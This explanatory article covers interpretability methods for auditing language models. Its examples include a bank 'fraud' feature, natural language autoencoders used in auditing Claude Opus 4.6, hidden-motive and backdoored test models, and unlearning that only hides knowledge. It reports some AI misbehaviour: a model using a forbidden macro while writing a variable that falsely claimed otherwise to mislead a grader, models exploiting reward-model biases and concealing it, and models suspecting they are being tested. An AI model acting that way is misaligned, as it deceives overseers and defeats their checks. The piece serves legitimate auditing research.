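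Removing a feature may also have no effect even when the network uses it. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the score for "fish", and the next-best answer has a score of 2. Removing any one of them leaves "fish" ahead by 3 to 2. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Other components may also respond more strongly when one is missing, which would similarly hide its contribution. Removing a group of features together, as Deng and colleagues did, partly solves this problem but makes it harder to tell which link in the group was responsible.

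Changing the input can fail because a prompt can bring back the context it was meant to remove. "The keel lay alone in the workshop" contains no boat, but "keel" appears so often near "boat" that a text model may activate "boat" anyway. Describing the keel without naming it would help, as would using a photograph. Questions about invented properties have a similar weakness. Sobotka and colleagues found that examples in a prompt could override a grouping that a model had learned in training, so a prompt that lists several kinds of fish before asking about trout might teach the model the grouping it was meant to test.

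A successful intervention supports a conclusion only for the conditions the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions that work on a benchmark often fail on different inputs. If swapping "fish" for "bird" changes a model's answers about trout in questions about food, the same swap should also work in stories about rivers and with salmon in place of trout. An effect limited to the original questions would be much weaker evidence that the model treats trout as fish.

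## What an audit may conclude when it says a model represents a concept

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually audits it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from what the model writes, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. That evidence is getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors therefore also look at a model's internal activity, and may report that the model represents deception, fraud, or the fact that it is being tested.

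### What "the model represents fraud" can mean

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) borrows two terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the part of the system that does the representing, such as a direction or a neuron, and the content is what the representation stands for. Labelling a feature assigns a content to a vehicle. The hard part is justifying that content, such as *cat*, over a close alternative, such as *cat-shaped thing*.

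One philosopher they discuss, Jacqueline Harding, proposed three criteria in 2023. The vehicle must carry information about the property, the rest of the system must use that information, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent the property. An audit often needs two further claims, about the range of settings the feature covers and about its relations to other concepts. For a feature labelled "fraud", the claims are:

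| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates with fraud | it fires more on passages about fraud than on others | it may track a word such as "scam" |
| it covers fraud across settings | it fires on fraud in banks, elections and laboratories | the model may not use it |
| the model uses it | removing it changes the model's judgements about fraud | the effect may be limited to the prompts tested |
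| it can misrepresent | it fires on an honest message, and the model treats the message as fraud | its links to other concepts are unknown |
| it has the right relations to other concepts | the model applies to fraud what it learns about all crimes | other relations remain untested |

The claims become more demanding further down the table, but a feature can satisfy a later claim without satisfying every earlier one. For example, a model could use a feature that covers only financial fraud.

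Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence with a ladder of three rungs devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses some requests:

- Association: if activity in one layer predicts refusals, a researcher can decode refusal from that layer. The layer may still play no part in producing it.
- Intervention: if changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. The model may still have other ways to refuse.
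- Counterfactual: for one prompt on which the model complied, a researcher may claim that a certain change would have made it refuse. Such a claim covers that prompt alone.

Evidence from one rung does not support claims from a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders and written feature descriptions on the lowest rung. A description that predicts when a feature fires is useful, but they note that such descriptions can score well even for random structure.

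It is easy to mistake a feature that correlates with a concept for one the model uses. Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's output when researchers steered with it. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features looked as if they might stand for blue.

Misrepresentation is harder to test, because a feature can be in error only if it represents something other than whatever makes it fire. Suppose a bank sends a customer an honest message in the style of a scam, and the "fraud" feature fires. If the model warns the customer, it has treated an honest message as fraud, which supports the label. If its answer doesn't change, the feature may represent only the style, although the model could also have overridden the feature because of better evidence.

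Knowing what a feature represents is also not enough to tell how the model is using it. A "fraud" feature could fire when a model reads about a fraud, refuses to help with one or commits one. Williams and colleagues make the same point about whole statements, noting that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire.

### An invented audit of a "fraud" feature

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to read customers' messages, and an auditor finds a "fraud" feature beneath "finance" in a co-activation graph, with a containment of 0.95. The auditor wants to know what the bank can do with the feature, which depends on which relation the edge represents.

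| Relation | What "fraud" would stand for | Detection | Steering | If the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind-of | financial fraud | finds financial fraud only | a change to how the model treats all finance should reach fraud too | evidence against financial fraud only |
| part-of | a false entry in a set of accounts | finds the entry, but misses frauds without one | a change to how the model treats accounts need not reach the entry | other frauds remain possible |
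| role | a payment obtained by deceit | needs the deceit in view as well as the payment | should change how the model judges a payment, not whether it sees one | means little if only the payment is visible |
| context | any fraud, but the feature fires only in financial text | misses fraud elsewhere | removing "finance" may switch "fraud" off | means little outside finance |

To narrow this down, the auditor collects 1,000 passages about fraud. Half are about financial fraud, such as card scams and forged invoices, and half are about other kinds, such as faked laboratory results and forged ballots. The feature fires on 450 of the 500 financial passages but on 20 of the others.

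Those counts fit two of the rows. The feature may stand for financial fraud, in which case its label is too broad, or it may stand for fraud in general but fire only in a financial setting. Amplifying it in a passage about faked laboratory results could help distinguish the two. If the model starts calling the results dishonest, that would support the general reading; if it starts writing about banks, that would support the narrower one. The auditor could not have learned this from financial text alone because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a method cannot recover two properties separately when they always change together in the data.

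The auditor's 1,000 passages may also miss settings where the feature fires. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write texts that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An auditor could have an agent try to make the feature fire with texts about frauds that involve no money.

The 50 missed financial passages show a different problem, in the domain where a reader of the graph would have expected the detector to work best. Forty of them describe Ponzi schemes, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. On all 40, a narrower "Ponzi scheme" feature fires and "fraud" does not, as in absorption. Counting a passage as fraud when either feature fires raises the number of financial passages found from 450 to 490.

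Steering with a parent feature can have unwanted effects even when the link is kind-of. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with three circuits. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to hospital instead. All three are kinds of concealment, so suppressing a "concealment" parent could disable the two protective circuits along with the dangerous one. In the bank's case, suppressing "finance" to prevent fraud would also interfere with honest banking.

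A claim of absence is the most demanding of all. Suppose the feature stays silent on 1,000 messages, and the auditor wants to conclude that none describes fraud. If 75 of them described fraud that had nothing to do with money, and the feature missed each one independently with probability 0.96, the chance of missing all 75 would be

$$0.96^{75} \approx 0.05.$$

The feature could therefore stay inactive even if there were dozens of such frauds. Its inactivity is much stronger evidence against financial fraud, because the probability that it would miss two cases is only 0.01. But that figure also assumes that misses are independent. If all the financial frauds were Ponzi schemes, the feature could miss every one.

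### Natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Auditors do not have to work with a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used before it released Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of internal activity, *h*, into a written explanation, *z*. The second, AR, tries to rebuild the vector from the explanation alone. Training reduces the average error,

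$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2.$$

The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the vectors. The reconstruction error does not reward explanations for being true or readable. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies of the model on summaries of text, then penalised explanations that departed too far from that style.

The explanations often include invented details. For an input about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation referred to a particular Korean historical source that the input never mentioned. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses and check it by other means.

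Those checks matter because each audit finding assumes a particular relation between concepts. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which could have reflected either a Russian topic or a representation of the user as a Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. These examples are strong evidence for the second reading because they are independent of the NLA.

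In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but deception usually requires an intention to mislead, so a false report is not necessarily a kind of deception. The references appeared only at the token where the model gave the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of SAE features also indicated that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it more than on the tool.

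The system card released with Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from training in which the model used a macro after being told not to, and its script contained a variable stating that it had used none. NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. A variable can mislead only someone who might read it, so the claim requires the model to represent a grader in the role of reader, as well as a false statement.

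To see whether models use such representations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a rule rewarding even ones. It almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, converted both versions to vectors and added the difference to the model's activity at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. This is evidence that the model used the representation in a toy task, but it doesn't directly test the macro case.

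### Evaluation awareness and a missing parent

The most systematic checks concerned whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. A safety evaluation is a kind of test, while exam-style wording is only a setting in which tests often occur. The researchers built an automated grader to count explanations about safety evaluations and reject those about exam-style wording. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 explanations.

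Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware of being tested if any explanation passed. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations had picked up the topic rather than a belief that the model was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

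The model's actual suspicion isn't observable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, rose when they steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often the model is suspicious. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a very long response.

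The same study gives a clear example of a dictionary missing a parent concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, shared 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases.

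An SAE trained on general text had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias itself. An auditor who relied on that SAE could have described a set of unrelated quirks. NLA explanations sometimes mentioned the general concept, even though the invented documents were not in the NLA's training text. But explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned only specific biases, so auditors who report that a concept is absent have to specify which layer they examined.

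Even with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), agents failed to find the hidden motive in most attempts. They succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

### Neurons as detectors and auditing aids

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons could be used to detect harmful text and steer models without any extra training. They chose neurons by the passages that activated them most, by automated descriptions, and by the words they contributed to the output. These neurons were generally better at detection than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.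 A neuron that works for one task may not work for the other, because what makes it fire can differ from what it contributes to the output, as with the "John" neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviours hidden by further training. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a blind test on 68 small modifications to language models. Of these, 58 contained a hidden behaviour, such as an invented belief or a secret word that the model would hint at but never reveal, and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model with a hidden behaviour three times under each of three conditions:

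| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| the model's outputs | 40% |
| outputs, plus steering along the directions that training had changed most | 61% |
| both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. Output tests alone would have supported the false conclusion that the model had no such behaviour.

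These results show that neurons help to identify a behaviour that training has added. An auditor can often do this without a full account of how the concepts are related. But the auditor here had an advantage over anyone examining an ordinary model, because Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its state before the extra training. Another copy of Opus 5.5 also graded the answers against descriptions of what each model had learned, and no such descriptions would exist for an unknown flaw.

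### Hidden knowledge and claims of absence

The strongest evidence against inferring from a model's behaviour that it lacks a concept comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Some of the models scored close to 25 per cent on the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which is what guessing would give.

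Comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking it to choose a letter, produced a different result. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the unlearning.

The methods seemed to hide knowledge in two ways. With some, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption in the model's computation. The knowledge was still there but unavailable in that setting, so this is a case of contextual dependence. Other methods let an answer form partway through the network and then suppressed it near the output.

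Interventions supported this account. For two methods, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activity in one direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from between 32 and 47 per cent to between 72 and 84 per cent. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also brought back some correct answers.

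Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without examining the network's internals. They retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other such facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on this second set returned to 88 per cent of its original level.

None of this shows that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, because a different way of asking or a different intervention might recover it. An audit can report only that particular methods failed to find it.

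Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It states that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low, but not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. It also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. An internal feature could support the claim about pervasive misalignment only if it covered the kinds of misalignment in question, and its inactivity in tested contexts would be little evidence about untested ones.

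### When a validated detector is enough

Someone who only needs an alarm could reasonably find much of this unnecessary. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, simple classifiers trained on internal activity resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) with a tiny fraction of the compute another language model would need. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that run such a classifier first. These classifiers need no named features. Anthropic had already found in 2024 that training a classifier on raw activity was a strong alternative to training it on features.

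*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends this attitude more generally, recommending that researchers start from the most important safety problems and judge methods by how much progress they bring on those problems. Williams and colleagues offer some philosophical support, doubting that a network has one true division into parts and suggesting that different divisions may suit control, prediction and the detection of deception.

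For the invented bank, this argument is right. Let *m* be the share of frauds that involve money. The "fraud" feature then catches

$$0.90m + 0.04(1-m)$$

of all frauds. If *m* is 0.95 in the bank's messages, the feature catches 86 per cent. The bank can measure that figure on its own labelled messages, decide whether the misses are tolerable and add the "Ponzi scheme" feature to reduce them. It doesn't need to know whether the link to "finance" is kind-of or contextual.

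But if a university used the same feature to screen complaints about research, where perhaps 10 per cent of frauds involve money, it would catch only 13 per cent of frauds. An auditor could predict this drop from knowing that the feature depends on finance, but not from validating the feature at the bank. The feature would also catch a smaller share of frauds at the bank if fraudsters learned to avoid financial language, or if more customers began to report forged documents.

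Showing that a direction detects a concept also does not show that steering along it will work. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn that classifiers of internal activity detect correlations, not causal variables. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from questions that Anthropic had used to detect such behaviours worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

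A validated detector is therefore enough for flagging cases like those in the validation set, provided the set is large enough and someone keeps checking that new cases resemble it. An auditor needs evidence about what the detector represents to use it in a new setting, steer with it, or treat a negative result as proof of absence.

### What an audit report should state about a feature

Readers can judge these uses only if the audit report includes the details. The entries below are for the bank's "fraud" feature and use further invented figures where needed.

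| Item | Entry for the "fraud" feature |
|---|---|
| model, layer and unit | the bank's current model, layer 20, one SAE feature, active at any strength above zero, counted by passage |
| content claimed | fraud that involves money, though a response to the wording of scams is not ruled out |
| cases found, by setting | 450 of 500 financial frauds, 20 of 500 others |
| false alarms | 10 of 500 honest financial messages |
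| known gaps | 40 passages about Ponzi schemes, where a narrower feature fires instead |
| relation to "finance" | containment of 0.95; kind-of and contextual readings both still possible |
| evidence of use | removing the feature changed the model's verdict on 60 of 100 fraudulent messages; removing a random direction of the same size changed 4 |
| who judged the cases | two bank investigators, who agreed on 96 per cent |
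| uses supported | flagging financial fraud in the bank's own messages |
| uses not supported | screening other kinds of text, or concluding that messages contain no fraud |
| when to repeat the tests | after further training, or when the mix of messages changes |
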